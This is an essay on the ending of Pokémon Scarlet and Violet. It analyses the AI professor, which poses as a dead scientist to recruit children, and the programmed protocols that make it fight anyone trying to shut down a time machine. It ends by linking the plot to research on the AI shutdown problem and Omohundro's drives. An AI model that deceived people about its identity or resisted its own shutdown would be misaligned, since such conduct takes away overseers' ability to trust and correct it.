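# The AI professor in Pokémon Scarlet and Violet and the Paradise Protection Protocol

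## The professor, the time machine and the AI copy

*Pokémon Scarlet* and *Pokémon Violet* are role-playing games for the Nintendo Switch, released on 18 November 2022. The Japanese studio Game Freak developed them, with Shigeru Ohmori as director and Ryota Muranaka as writer. Near the end of the story, the player meets a robot with the memories of a dead scientist. The robot asks the player to shut down the scientist's time machine, and warns that it will probably attack anyone who tries because of how the scientist programmed it.

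Nintendo had sold 28.28 million copies of the games by the end of March 2026, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 19.86 million, Switch tops 155.92 million* (2026). Even the fraction of buyers who finish the story is a large audience for a plot about switching off a machine, and many of those players are children. In Japan, the games won best scenario and best character at the Famitsu Dengeki Game Awards 2022, according to Nintendo Life's *Xenoblade Chronicles 3 Wins Best RPG at Famitsu Dengeki Game Awards 2022* (2023). Ohmori sent the ceremony a written message about Arven, the scientist's son. He had based the boy on his own experience of losing his parents young, according to *Shigeru Ohmori*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia Bulbapedia.

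### The games

Pokémon are creatures with powers such as fire or electricity, and there are more than a thousand kinds. According to The Pokémon Company's *Video Games*, players have collected Pokémon, battled with them, raised them to higher levels and traded them since the first releases in 1996. The player plays a Trainer, who catches a wild Pokémon by throwing a Poké Ball, a small capsule that holds the creature until its Trainer sends it out to fight. Each ball is linked to its owner's ID. Battles are a sport in these stories, but they also settle most serious conflicts, so it is normal for a plot about a dangerous machine to end in one.

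The games come in pairs for commercial and social reasons. Video Games Chronicle's *Pokemon Red and Blue almost had 65,000 different versions instead of 2* explains that the first two versions each contained some Pokémon that the other lacked, which encouraged players to buy a cable and trade. According to Kotaku, Shigeru Miyamoto of Nintendo told shareholders that Satoshi Tajiri, the series' creator, once joked to him that outselling Mario would take two copies per customer.

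*Scarlet* and *Violet* also differ in their story. Each version has its own professor, a first for the series, as The Pokémon Company International's *Release Date Revealed for Pokémon Scarlet and Pokémon Violet* (2022) announced. Sada is obsessed with the ancient past and Turo with the distant future, and the time machine brings creatures called Paradox Pokémon from the matching era. Nintendo Life's *Poll* (2022) traces the professors' names to the Spanish *pasado* and *futuro*, and the names of Koraidon and Miraidon, the rare "legendary" Pokémon on the two covers, to the Japanese for "ancient" and "future".

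| | *Scarlet* | *Violet* |
|---|---|---|
| Original professor | Sada | Turo |
| Origin of the Paradox Pokémon | Ancient past | Distant future |
| Legendary Pokémon | Koraidon | Miraidon |
| Paradox Pokémon at large in Paldea | Great Tusk | Iron Treads |
| The professor's childhood book | Scarlet Book | Violet Book |

Otherwise the professors' lines match almost word for word in the transcripts on Bulbapedia's *Professor Sada/Quotes* and *Professor Turo/Quotes* pages.

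The player is a new student at an academy in Paldea, a region that resembles Spain and Portugal, and spends most of the game riding around it on Koraidon or Miraidon. A Pokémon professor normally meets the player at the start to give them their first Pokémon and explain the task ahead. Kotaku Australia's *A Year Ago, Pokémon Scarlet and Violet's Ending Proved the Series' Potential* (2023) points out that the professor in these games only ever calls, always from the crater in the middle of the map.

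### The original professor's journals

On the way down into Area Zero, the floor of that crater, the player learns who the professor was. Four research stations along the route each hold two short journal entries. Bulbapedia's *Area Zero journals* has the full text.

In the earliest entries, the professor has traced a crystallised energy in the crater to a creature whose name is illegible, and has coined the word "Terastallizing" for the effect. The Tera Orb, a prototype device that uses the energy, attracts corporate funding, and the professor sets up a laboratory in a lighthouse on the coast. In the entries at the second station, the work moves back into the crater, to the Zero Lab at its deepest point. The team is smaller, the crystals make the experiments unstable, and the backers are nervous. The professor is exultant, and writes that paradise "will be ours to create".

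The third station gives a clearer picture of that paradise. The time machine has delivered its first Pokémon, Koraidon, when the professor was already "expecting one new life to treasure", almost certainly a baby. More ancient Pokémon follow. The professor wants to build a world like the one in the Scarlet Book, an explorer's account of the crater that has been a favourite since childhood. It would be a place "where we three can live happily together forever", presumably the professor, the partner and the child.

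By the fourth station, the partner has left, soon after the boy's birth. The professor mentions this in one sentence, in the middle of a complaint about needing more people and more time. The professor wonders whether a new helper could be trusted and how long one would take to understand the work, and ends the entry, "If only there were two of me." In the next entry, a new assistant has arrived who is "a bit rigid at times" but has a mind to rival the professor's own, and productivity has doubled. Together they have brought in a second Koraidon, and this one is aggressive.

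The professor never writes that the assistant is an AI, but the order of the entries strongly suggests it, and the AI professor later tells the player that it and the original professor worked on the time machine together. Another note, on a desk in the Zero Lab, is about the Poké Ball Lock System, a defence for the building.

The professor's son, Arven, grew up mostly alone in the lighthouse, according to Bulbapedia's *Arven*. The professor kept the first Koraidon there for a while and told him to keep it secret. After several people saw it attacking wild Pokémon, the professor took it back to the crater, and Arven never saw his parent alive again.

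The AI professor is the player's only source for how the original professor died. The two Koraidon fought over territory. The original professor misjudged the strength of the aggressive one, stepped in front of the other to protect it, and died of the injuries. The incident also wrecked Research Station No. 4. The first Koraidon, too weak to battle, fled the crater. The player finds it collapsed on a beach at the start of the game and rides it from then on.

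Bulbapedia's *Time machine* puts the building of the machine ten years before the player's story. That is too recent if the first Koraidon arrived before Arven's birth, because Arven is close to graduating when the player meets him. The order of events in the journals is safer to rely on than this date.

### The time machine and the danger to Paldea

The time machine sends Poké Balls to another point in time, where they catch Pokémon, and then brings them back to the present. Kotaku Australia identifies the balls as Master Balls, which never fail to catch their target. That would explain how they can work without a Trainer there to weaken the Pokémon first. The AI professor says a human could also make the outward journey but could not return.

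The time machine also needs no operator. The AI professor tells the player that it is still pulling in ancient Pokémon automatically, even as the two of them talk. Once started, the machine keeps running unless someone stops it, so the original professor's death did not slow it down.

The creatures' origin is uncertain. The AI professor refers to the ancient past or the distant future, while a living professor in *The Indigo Disk*, a 2023 expansion, refers to different timelines. The threat to Paldea is the same either way. Kotaku Australia compares the Paradox Pokémon to an invasive species, since they did not evolve alongside the plants and animals they now live among. The AI professor attributes their strength to a primal energy in *Scarlet* and to adaptations that Pokémon will acquire in the far future in *Violet*. Both versions of the AI professor judge this power too terrible for the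 present-day ecosystem to bear.

A barrier around Area Zero has so far held in most of the Paradox Pokémon, but it has begun to fail. Great Tusk, in *Scarlet*, and Iron Treads, in *Violet*, can break through it, and the AI professor expects others to follow and damage the region's ecosystem. By then the player has already fought a Great Tusk in the open country, so the breach is established. The player also knows these creatures can be dangerous, because Arven has spent much of the game looking for a cure for his dog-like Pokémon, Mabosstiff, which one in Area Zero nearly killed. Nobody in the story checks the prediction about the ecosystem, but it is plausible because the time machine keeps bringing more of them.

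### What the AI professor is

The AI professor says that a computer uses the original professor's knowledge and memories to calculate its every thought and action, which a robot body built to look exactly like the professor then carries out. People in the world of the games do not know how to make an AI this advanced on their own. The crystals in the Zero Lab make it possible, because their energy improves the performance of machinery as well as altering living things. The AI professor cannot leave the lab because the technology of its time could not keep it running without the crystals.

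The AI professor is less innocent than its role at the end might suggest. The time machine was already working when the assistant arrived, so the AI cannot have helped to invent it, but it speaks of the machine as something "we perfected". If the AI is the assistant described in the journals, it also helped to bring in the second Koraidon, which killed the AI's maker, but it never mentions this to the player.

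The original professor dreamed of a world in which ancient and present-day Pokémon would live together in harmony. The AI professor says its maker would have called the resulting destruction a natural part of life, but that, copy or not, it "cannot seem to find the logic" in letting such a tragedy happen. According to Kotaku Australia, the two differ in belief, as the AI has the professor's memories but does not share the view that the dream was worth the damage.

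The AI professor does not say when it began to disagree with the professor. Kotaku Australia argues that after the partner left, this digital copy was the only check on the professor's ambition. If so, it was a weak one. The professor wrote of having "no serious complaints" about the new assistant, which would be odd if the assistant wanted the project closed. The script is consistent with the AI professor changing its mind only when creatures began to get through the barrier, but also with it having doubts from the start that it kept to itself or could not act on.

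*The Indigo Disk* raises the question of where the idea for the copy came from. Long after the events in the Zero Lab, the player can meet the original professor by a mountain lake, at an earlier point in the professor's life when the time machine is still being planned. The player can ask whether this is the AI. The professor has never heard of such a thing but remarks that a robot with an AI personality "would be quite helpful", so the player may have planted the idea. However, this professor already has a son and has yet to build the machine, which contradicts the journals. Bulbapedia's *Professor Turo* takes the mismatch as a sign of a separate timeline, a possibility the professor also raises during the scene.

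### Posing as the professor

The AI professor cannot leave the crater, so it pretends to be its maker to recruit people who can reach it. It first contacts Clavell, the director of the academy, and asks him to put it in touch with the player. In its first call to the player, it introduces itself as Professor Sada (or Turo), reads out the player's student ID, and asks whether the player is travelling with Koraidon. If the player denies it, the AI mentions security camera footage. It then asks the player to keep looking after Koraidon, saying truthfully that it can no longer do so itself, though the player has no way of guessing why.

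The AI professor keeps calling as Koraidon recovers its abilities. Its messages are stiff ("I detect that Koraidon has regained some of its original power"), which seems much less odd on a second playthrough. Once Koraidon has regained everything except the power to battle, the AI professor also speaks to Arven, as his parent. It asks him and the player to bring the Scarlet Book down to the Zero Lab and says they will be helping with "the final step of the great Professor Sada's glorious research", though the errand's real purpose is to end that research. It also warns them about vicious Pokémon and powerful security systems, and advises them to bring friends. Two schoolmates join them: Nemona, a gifted battler, and Penny, who is good with computers.

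The pretence becomes less convincing as the group descends. Four locks bar the entrance to the Zero Lab from the outside, and the AI professor cannot open them, so it has to guide the group from station to station by voice. At one point it starts to tell Arven something, breaks off, and says it would rather talk face to face. At the last station it begins to stutter, announces a restart, then comes back and blames signal interference. Arven does not believe it, and he later admits that he had already suspected something but had wanted the voice to be real.

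The AI professor later apologises to Arven for hiding the truth but never explains why it did so. Clavell and Arven both thought the professor was alive, and the AI may have let them believe this because people were far more likely to enter a dangerous crater for a well-known scientist or a long-absent parent than for an unknown machine with news of a death. The people it recruited agreed to help without knowing who was asking or what the job was.

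The player enters the Zero Lab ahead of the others, who stay outside to fight the Paradox Pokémon that burst out when the door opened. The original professor lived and worked on the upper floor, where Bulbapedia's *Zero Lab* lists a bed, crystal samples and a whiteboard full of equations, with a photograph of a younger Arven pinned to it. The AI professor wakes from sleep mode there, orders the aggressive Koraidon back into its ball, and confesses that it has managed the laboratory in the original professor's place since the professor's death and made every call the player received. It wants the player to stop the time machine, which is still running by itself on the floor below. In the elevator down, it adds that this will mean overcoming "the greatest AI that the original professor ever devised".

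## The attempt to shut the machine down, step by step

When the elevator reaches the bottom floor, the player has already passed the first safeguard around the time machine and has the key to the second. Three more remain, and the AI professor seems to know about only one of them.

| Safeguard | What it does | Why the AI professor cannot remove it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four outside locks | Keep the Zero Lab shut | The releases are in the research stations, and it cannot leave the lab | The player visits all four stations |
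| ID in the Scarlet or Violet Book | Prevents anyone from stopping the machine without the book | The book is on the surface | Arven brings the book and the player puts it on the pedestal |
| First override | Makes the AI professor fight the player | The system's programming outranks its wishes | The player wins the battle |
| Paradise Protection Protocol | Seizes the AI professor again and locks other people's Poké Balls | It has no warning and cannot resist | The player's Koraidon or Miraidon is in a ball with the original professor's ID |
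| Automatic reboot | Restarts the machine after a stop | It is part of the reboot system | It leaves through the time machine |

### The locks and the book

The AI professor controls some of the doors in the crater. At the top, it identifies the four visitors by their biometrics and lets them through to the lower level, but it cannot release the four locks on the Zero Lab. The visitors must release each lock from a panel in a different research station, and they have to fight to reach the stations. *The Way Home*, a guide to this part of the story on the fan site Serebii, lists a wild Glimmora outside the first station and Paradox Pokémon outside the second and third.

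The AI professor never says who fitted the locks or why. TV Tropes' *Characters / Pokémon Scarlet and Violet*, a page in a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, lists them among the original professor's precautions against a shutdown. But they may have had little to do with protecting the machine. They were on the outside of the door, where locks work at least as well for keeping something in, and they held back several dangerous Paradox Pokémon until the player opened it.

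Stopping the machine takes the original professor's ID, which the professor hid inside the Scarlet or Violet Book. The AI professor finds it typical of its maker to have put "the final key" there. According to Bulbapedia's *Violet Book*, the copy in *Violet* has "Turo" written on it in clumsy handwriting, presumably a child's. The book belonged in the lighthouse laboratory, out of the AI professor's reach. The AI professor needed Arven as well as the player because, it tells him, nobody else can get into that laboratory. Arven has already taken the book, and he hands it to the player at the second research station.

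The weakness of hiding an ID in an object is that anyone holding the object can use it. The pedestal in the time machine room accepts the book from the player, a student who has never met its owner. The system still treats the shutdown attempt as an attack, even though the player has presented the correct ID in the correct place. The script leaves open whether it would have treated the original professor any differently.

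### The warning and the first override

Before the player touches the pedestal, the AI professor warns that it will "most likely" attack, because the system's programming can override the AI's own desires. It would then be a battle machine, bound to defeat anyone its code identifies as an obstacle. It says its skill comes from an analysis of every battle fought by Paldea's Champions, the region's top-ranked Trainers, but thinks the player can win because of the bond between the player and their Pokémon.

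This is much more candid than the phone calls that brought the player here, but it comes very late. If the player refuses to help in the elevator, the AI professor only begs, and the elevator arrives at the same floor anyway. After the warning, though, the AI professor lets the player prepare and choose when to use the book.

According to several summaries, including Bulbapedia's article on the time machine, the AI professor's programming stops it from switching off the machine itself. The script shows that the system can take over the AI professor when somebody else tries to stop the machine, but not what would happen if the AI professor itself put the book on the pedestal. The override would probably start before it could finish. In that case, the AI professor needs another person both to carry the book and to beat it in a fight.

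As the player sets down the book, the AI professor says, "Please. Defeat me." It then says that its dream is finally within reach and that the player is not getting in the way. From this point, the game replaces some of the letters in its speech with similar-looking symbols, so that the text looks corrupted. Its eyes glow cyan, and the controls rise out of the player's reach. According to Bulbapedia, the machine then starts up and drops a Master Ball containing the first Pokémon used in its defence, a newly caught Slither Wing in *Scarlet* or Iron Moth in *Violet*.

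The game also changes the message that opens the fight. Normally the player reads that a Trainer has challenged them, but according to TV Tropes, here they read that AI Sada or AI Turo "has initiated a battle!" The new wording fits an opponent who asked to lose a moment earlier.

Mechanically, this is a normal battle against a very strong opponent. The AI professor has six Paradox Pokémon, five at level 66 and one at level 67. According to the Pokémon walkthrough site Marriland, Sada always begins with Slither Wing but chooses the next four to counter the player's current Pokémon, which fits a machine that has studied the Champions. When it sends out its last Pokémon, it puts the player's chance of winning at zero, although the player can still win.

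### The brief return of control

The defeated AI professor first calls the result impossible, then thanks the player. The time machine appears to have shut down. Arven, Nemona and Penny run in, and the AI professor looks at Arven, remarks on how much he has grown, and begins to apologise for leaving him alone for so long. It has said most of his name when the system interrupts.

The games never explain why losing a battle frees the AI professor. The simplest answer is that the system had orders to defeat an obstacle and had run out of Pokémon to do it with.

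The AI professor is surprised by what happens next. It had correctly predicted the first override, including the moment that would trigger it, but now it cries out that this cannot be happening. It asks whether keeping the machine running was "truly all the professor cared about". Then it apologises to the children, tells them this is too much for them, and orders them to run.

The AI professor's surprise is odd, because it has the original professor's memories. The original professor may have built the second defence after making the copy, or hidden it from the copy. The journals do not settle the question, but either explanation would mean that the professor had prepared for the AI professor to fail. If the AI professor had known about the last defence, it could have warned the player, as it did with the first override.

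### The Paradise Protection Protocol

The new defence is the Paradise Protection Protocol. Its Japanese name translates as "Paradise Defense Program", according to Bulbapedia. Both names recall the paradise that the original professor wrote about in the journals. The room glows, the protocol takes control of the AI professor, and the aggressive Koraidon or Miraidon comes out to fight.

The on-screen message shows the takeover as it happens. As TV Tropes quotes it, the message starts as an ordinary challenge from AI Sada or AI Turo, then breaks up into static, blocks and question marks. Two sentences flash past too quickly for most players to read. One is that the protocol has initialized, and the other is that the AI professor "has no intention of fighting any more!" When the text settles, the challenger's name has changed to the Paradise Protection Protocol.

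The protocol also switches on the Poké Ball Lock System. In a note in the Zero Lab, the original professor wrote that the system would "better defend" the building by identifying the IDs associated with specific Poké Balls. The rest of the note has faded, so the player learns what the system does only when they choose a Pokémon and its ball will not open. Their friends' Poké Balls will not open either.

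Bulbapedia's *History of Poké Balls* compares the lock to a jamming signal at Aether Paradise, a foundation's sanctuary for wild Pokémon in the earlier games *Pokémon Sun* and *Pokémon Moon*. That signal blocks only empty balls, so nobody can catch the Pokémon there, but Trainers can still send out their own. The professor's system also locks balls that contain Pokémon, leaving an intruder with none to fight with.

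However, the system has to make an exception because the protocol also fights with Pokémon. If it locked every ball in the room, it would lock up its own Koraidon. The original professor therefore exempted any ball that carried the professor's ID. The system checks the ball regardless of who throws it or why, much as a card reader opens a door for a stolen card.

The player has such a ball, Koraidon's, which Arven handed over near the start of the game, glad to be rid of the Pokémon that had taken up so much of his parent's attention. According to Bulbapedia's *Koraidon (game)*, the ball is still registered to Sada's ID when the protocol starts. The AI professor mentioned the ball's history in its first call, many hours earlier, in what sounds like small talk at the time: "Its Poké Ball was also originally mine."

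The AI professor probably did not plan this. It made sure that the player brought Koraidon to the crater, but the group needed Koraidon to glide down into Area Zero. Its alarm when the protocol starts would also be strange if it had an answer ready. The gap in the lock also depends on timing. Bulbapedia notes that Koraidon is registered to the player's own ID by the time the player can use it in ordinary battles, after this fight. If that change had come before the fight, the lock would presumably have worked.

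The dialogue never states an intention to kill, so how far the protocol would go is less certain than many summaries suggest. Bulbapedia says the professor programmed it to defend the machine even by killing people, Marriland says it wants to exterminate the player, and TV Tropes describes attempted murder. In the script, the protocol says that it will eliminate obstacles to its goals and that the player will fall and become a foundation for its dream. These threats are serious enough that the AI professor tells everyone to run, but a Pokémon villain might also use "eliminate" and "fall" about a battle.

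### A battle the player cannot lose

The player can keep trying other Pokémon indefinitely while their friends encourage them. According to Nintendo Life's *Pokémon Scarlet & Violet Guide*, the only way forward is to scroll to the bottom of the menu and choose the Koraidon or Miraidon the player has been riding all game. It has been unable to battle since it lost to the creature it now faces, and it was too frightened to help outside the lab. Now it changes into its battle form for the first time since the player took charge of it.

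On paper, it should struggle. It is at level 68, while the protocol's Koraidon is at level 72 and carries the title "Guardian of Paradise". But the game has fixed the fight in the player's favour, and Bulbapedia sets out the rules for the *Violet* version:

- The enemy Miraidon always opens with Taunt, a move that stops the player from using Endure for the first three turns. Endure lets a Pokémon survive an otherwise knockout blow with 1 HP, or hit point.
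- The player's Miraidon survives such blows with 1 HP anyway, whether or not it has used Endure.
- Neither side can land a critical hit, a lucky strike that does extra damage, and the usual random variation in damage is switched off.
- The enemy's Electric Terrain, an effect that covers the battlefield, lasts for eight turns. When it ends, the game makes the player Terastallize, if they have not already done so, and use an attack called Tera Blast every turn until the enemy goes down.

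The original professor's first Koraidon, sent out from the professor's Poké Ball, defeats the protocol with the help of Terastallizing, which requires a Tera Orb, a device the professor invented.

Because the rules are fixed, the player can lose the first battle, which the AI professor thought they could win, but not the second, which it thought was too much for them. Someone playing for the first time does not know this, so watching Koraidon cling on with 1 HP while their other Pokémon are locked away can be tense, without the anticlimax of losing and having to start again. Marriland tells readers anxious about the second battle that they "actually can't lose".

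It also means that the victory is poor evidence of how strong the protocol is. Finding the one ball that opens is a real solution to the lock and makes sense within the story, but the developers had already decided how the fight afterwards would end. Players never find out what the protocol would have done with an obstacle it defeated.

### The machine that restarts itself

The player wins and frees the AI professor for the second time. Twice now, the system has overridden what the AI professor wanted, and the player has beaten the system against the original professor's wishes. The AI professor is astonished that anyone could defy its maker's "final protections".

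The player has stopped the machine, but the AI professor now tells the group that it won't stay off while the AI is still there. "It appears I myself am part of the system," the AI says, referring to the system that reboots the machine after a stop. The word "appears" suggests that the AI has only just found this out, and it hadn't mentioned it when it asked for help.

The AI professor calls itself "inextricably connected" to the machine, but the script doesn't explain how the connection works or how soon the reboot would come. The AI professor also doesn't discuss whether someone could cut the connection, or switch off or dismantle the robot. It has already decided to travel to the era that the original professor dreamed of, which it also wants to see for itself.

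This disables the last safeguard by removing one of its parts, the AI professor. The time machine runs once more to carry the AI professor out of the present, then shuts down with nothing left to restart it. According to Bulbapedia, the AI professor takes the Scarlet or Violet Book along, so the professor's ID leaves Paldea too. The AI professor cannot return, because the only machine that could bring it back has stopped.

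It is unclear whether the AI professor survives, since it depends on the lab's crystals. The protocol's takeover leaves crystals on its hand and clothing, and TV Tropes suggests these may be enough to power it. That is a reasonable guess from the visuals, but the AI professor never mentions it.

The shutdown stops new Paradox Pokémon from arriving but does not affect those already in Area Zero. Nobody gets another chance to turn the machine on. When the player returns in *The Indigo Disk*, they redirect the lab's elevator to a cavern deeper underground, which, according to Bulbapedia, leaves the time machine room inaccessible.

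## Whose will the AI professor expresses

Within a few minutes, the AI professor begs the player to defeat it, warns them not to get in the way of its dream, tells Arven how proud it is of him and threatens to eliminate everyone in the room, using "I" throughout. It explains this by saying that it has desires the system's programming can override. Kotaku Australia instead interprets the battle lines as the dead scientist speaking, while other critics focus more on what that scientist did to Arven. The farewell speech suggests that the AI professor has become a person in its own right.

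### The dead professor in the machine

In its November 2023 essay on the ending, Kotaku Australia describes the first override as the return of the original professor, whose personality "completely overwrites" the copy. Its main evidence is the name tag on the dialogue box, which changes from "AI Turo" to "Professor Turo" so that the player knows who is speaking "from beyond the grave". The essay also contrasts the AI professor's politeness with the voice in the battle, which sneers at the player's ideas and skill. The change is a nasty surprise because the player can normally rely on the professor in this series.

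The essay leaves out another piece of evidence for this view. After the first battle, AI Sada says, "She has finally been stopped", and AI Turo says "He". Because the pronoun changes with the professor, the line must be about the human professor and not the time machine. The AI professor talks as if the player has just beaten its maker. During the battle, it also speaks with its maker's tastes, showing off the power of the ancient past, or the distant future, and asking, "Splendid, isn't it?", although it had called that power terrible a few minutes earlier.

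But the voice also talks like a computer. It boasts about its data and says its own critical hit was "just as calculated". When the player lands one, it reports an error and starts recalculating. It even asks whether the player expects to win with a "human brain", though the original professor had one too. Whoever is speaking shares the professor's dream but does not seem to think of itself as human.

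The name tag is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI professor has called itself Professor Sada or Turo since its first phone call. The message that opens the first battle still names the challenger as AI Sada or AI Turo. In the second battle, the challenger is the Paradise Protection Protocol, which also talks about "my paradise" and "my dream". If the names on the screen identify the speaker, then security software can claim the professor's dream as its own, and the first battle can be explained without the professor returning from the dead.

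The corrupted lettering does not show which of the two speakers is talking either. It continues through the AI professor's thanks, its apology to the children and its order to run, none of which helps the time machine. A little of it also appears in an earlier call, just after the AI professor restarts. It seems to indicate a fault in the robot, whichever speaker is in control.

Kotaku Australia's essay is less definite elsewhere, where it says that the professor's "programming" takes over and that the professor's fixation lives on in the machine. This version is easier to defend. The original professor built a system to fight anyone who tried to stop the time machine, and the system could use the professor's memories in its speeches. People carry out a dead person's will in a similar way, without supposing that the person has returned. This reading would also explain why the AI professor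 says that its maker has been stopped, since the only way left to stop the original professor is to beat the system. Destructoid's article on the ending takes roughly this view, describing the player as dismantling the "last vestiges" of the dead professor's project.

The lines that sound most like the original professor come after the first battle, when the AI professor sees Arven. It tells him how big he has grown and that it is proud of him, then breaks off after "my..." and apologises for leaving him alone. The AI professor later says that it watched the children's adventures from the lab, so it should have known how big he was. A parent who had last seen him as a small boy would be more likely to remark on it. If the dead professor comes back at any point, it is more likely to be here than during the battle, and the professor who comes back is sorry. However, the AI professor could be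 speaking from its own copy of the professor's memories of Arven as a small boy.

### The AI professor as a separate person

The AI professor speaks of its "own desires" before the first battle, and it disagrees with its maker about the damage to Paldea. The best evidence that it is someone other than its maker comes after the second battle, when its speech is back to normal and nothing is controlling it. It tells the children that watching them made it jealous, though it could simply explain the reboot problem and leave.

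The AI professor envied the way they looked after their friends, trained for their battles and faced great enemies to save someone they loved. These roughly match the game's three storylines, about Penny's friends, Nemona's love of battling and Arven's search for a cure for Mabosstiff. It also envied the player's flights on Koraidon or Miraidon. It wishes it were as free as they are to look for what it might "treasure above all else".

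This changes the meaning of a call from much earlier in the game. After the player beats the first Titan, one of the oversized Pokémon guarding the herbs that Arven needs, the AI professor tells them that their route is "not fixed but open before you" and encourages them to explore whenever something makes them curious. At the time, this sounds like the advice any Pokémon professor would give a new Trainer, but the speaker is a machine that cannot leave its own building.

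Stopping the machine is only part of the AI professor's reason for leaving. Looking forward to the other world, it asks whether this is how it feels to have your heart race "with the thrill of adventure". The original professor surely knew that feeling, since they had loved an explorer's book from childhood and built a time machine because of it. The AI professor has all of those memories but still has to ask, which makes more sense if it is feeling something for the first time.

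However, the AI professor's wish is very familiar. It says it will go to the world "that I have dreamed of". In the elevator, it treated the dream as somebody else's and asked the player to destroy it. During the first override, the dream became "my dream". Now that the AI professor is free, it talks about the dream in much the same way as the system that had controlled it. It also tells Arven that it inherited "all the thoughts and wishes of the professor". Kotaku Australia concludes that the AI's programming still contains pieces of its creator's hopes, even after it has broken with the creator's plan. The AI professor's choice to leave is also not entirely free, because it believes the machine will restart if it stays.

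The English pronouns may not be reliable evidence. The games' writers worked in Japanese, which often leaves out words like "I" and "my" where English needs them, so the translators may have had to decide whose dream it was. The Japanese name of the last defence, "Paradise Defense Program", is firmer evidence, and it favours a program over a ghost, at least in the second battle.

The AI professor's wish can still be its own even if it is inherited, since people get many of their ambitions from their parents. The original professor pursued the wish by bringing the creatures to Paldea and would have accepted the damage as natural, while the AI professor makes a one-way trip to the creatures, alone, which leaves Paldea safer. The original professor could have made the same trip but did not, so the copied memories and wishes do not explain why the AI professor chose to go.

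According to an essay in The Escapist about Arven and Penny, the professor's death leaves Arven with "only a cold AI". That is a fair description of the voice on the phone, which reads out student IDs and checks everyone's vital signs, but it fits the farewell much less well.

### Arven and his parent

The Escapist's essay is mainly about Arven, and to him it may matter less who is speaking in the battle than why his parent never came home. Kotaku Australia's essay also emphasizes neglect. It connects the professor to the adults who fail to stop bullying at the academy and to Larry, an exhausted workaholic who leads one of the region's Gyms. The games encourage everyone to find their own "treasure", and the essay presents the professor as someone who did so and lost sight of everyone else.

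In this reading, the AI mostly shows how far the professor's obsession went. In the journals, the professor wished for a second self, and the AI doubled the laboratory's productivity. The professor could have used the extra time to go home to Arven but used it to bring in more Pokémon.

Arven's anger is visible from the start. According to Bulbapedia, when Nemona recognises him as the professor's son, he tells her that his parentage does not matter. A writer for The Escapist compares him to a "latchkey kid", a child who comes home from school to an empty house, and describes a similar childhood, except that the writer's parents came home most nights. Another Escapist essay, on the quality of the games' writing, describes Mabosstiff as the only emotional support Arven had while growing up. His hunt for the herbs is more desperate because he could lose the only family he can count on.

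The AI professor tries to comfort Arven before it leaves. It says it understands the professor better than anyone, because it inherited the professor's thoughts, and tells him, "Your mother truly loved you", or "Your father" in *Violet*. Arven does not accept this, and the AI professor replies, "No? I suppose you're right," and apologises.

The AI professor tells Arven that his parent loved him. No one could be better placed to know, but it drops the claim as soon as he objects. Its reply would make sense whether Arven doubts the claim or does not want to hear it from a copy. It stops speaking for the professor when Arven asks it to, which a program built only to carry out the professor's wishes would have little reason to do.

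The Escapist's essay says Arven seems to forgive his parent, understands what the professor was trying to do, and finds joy in his new friends. He can forgive the professor and still reject the AI professor's message, but the exchange makes his forgiveness look less complete than the essay suggests.

Ohmori has said that Arven grew out of the early loss of his own parents, which is the closest the game's makers have come to commenting on the ending. Bulbapedia traces the remark to a March 2023 article in Famitsu, a Japanese games magazine. Arven had beaten Kirby to the prize for best character at the Famitsu Dengeki awards, according to Bulbagarden.

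Ohmori's reported remark is good evidence that a child's loss was important to the story from the beginning. It is weaker evidence for a story about neglect, because a parent's death is different from a parent staying at work. It does not settle anything about the AI, though someone who lost his parents early might well imagine a parent's voice coming back to say sorry.

The story can be about Arven, a neglected son, regardless of who is speaking in the battles. A month after release, Kotaku Australia praised the finale for "keeping human connection central" while introducing new lore. But Arven's story does not explain why the AI professor expresses envy and excitement about the journey in its farewell. If the AI professor were there only to show what his parent had become, it could have left after the apology.

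### The living professor at the Crystal Pool

In *The Indigo Disk*, the player meets a living professor at the Crystal Pool, a mountain lake in Kitakami, and can compare the professor with the copy. If the player brings up the AI, the professor replies, "Now that's an idea", and likes it for the same practical reason that appears in the journals, which is that it would help with the work. The professor shows no sign of wanting to live on after death, so the scene gives little support to the idea that the copy was meant for that purpose.

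The living professor and the AI professor sound alike. Both repeatedly invite the player to ask more questions, in nearly the same words, and both leave with "I bid you adieu!", so some of the AI professor's stiffness must come from its maker. The living professor can also be tactless. If the player calls Koraidon a precious partner, the professor starts to say that this attachment is irrelevant, then apologises for being rude. This is much milder than the contempt in the battles, although the professor may have become harsher with age.

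The scene also helps us judge what the AI professor told Arven. Asked about family, the professor hesitates, then mentions a son who must be "quite lonely". A little later, the professor trades a treasured copy of the Scarlet or Violet Book for a newer book about Area Zero, and talks of going home to enjoy "a bit of downtime with a good book". The professor does think about the boy, and going home might do the boy some good, but the book is the reason for the trip.

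The trade is another reason to doubt that the scene takes place earlier in the original professor's life, because the original professor later hid an ID in that childhood book and could not easily have done so after giving it away. The scene is better evidence of the professor's character than of the AI's origin.

### The makers' silence and the manga

Game Freak does not appear to have explained whose will the AI professor expresses, either in the battles or at the end. An adaptation may eventually have to choose an answer. The manga *Pokémon Adventures* began its story based on these games in August 2023, according to Bulbapedia's *Scarlet & Violet arc (Adventures)*. The chapters listed there include battles with the Titans and the school gang Team Star, but no battles in Area Zero.

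The manga has already given Turo a larger part in the early story by having him tell its hero, Violet, to look for the herbs. The plot summary in Bulbapedia's *Arven (Adventures)* stops when Turo phones Arven and asks him to bring Violet to the lighthouse. Nemona has also just called for help, and Arven, angry at his father's selfishness, wants to go to her instead.

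## How well the story represents the shutdown problem

In both battles, no matter who is speaking, the player is trying to switch off a machine whose maker wanted it to keep running. AI safety researchers study a related difficulty called the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI system that neither prevents nor manipulates its own shutdown. They do not appear to have written about *Scarlet* and *Violet*, and any likeness between the games and the research may be accidental.

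### Why a machine might resist

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave an early and influential explanation of why a capable machine might not allow this.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't play chess if someone turns it off. That is a very bad outcome by its own standards, so it will act to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to a change of goal. If an arsonist persuades a book-loving machine to burn books, the machine will work against what it now values, so it has a reason to guard its present goal.

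Omohundro expects these tendencies in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them. Simple barriers would not be enough, because a machine that benefits from getting past a barrier will treat it as a problem to solve.

### The four conditions

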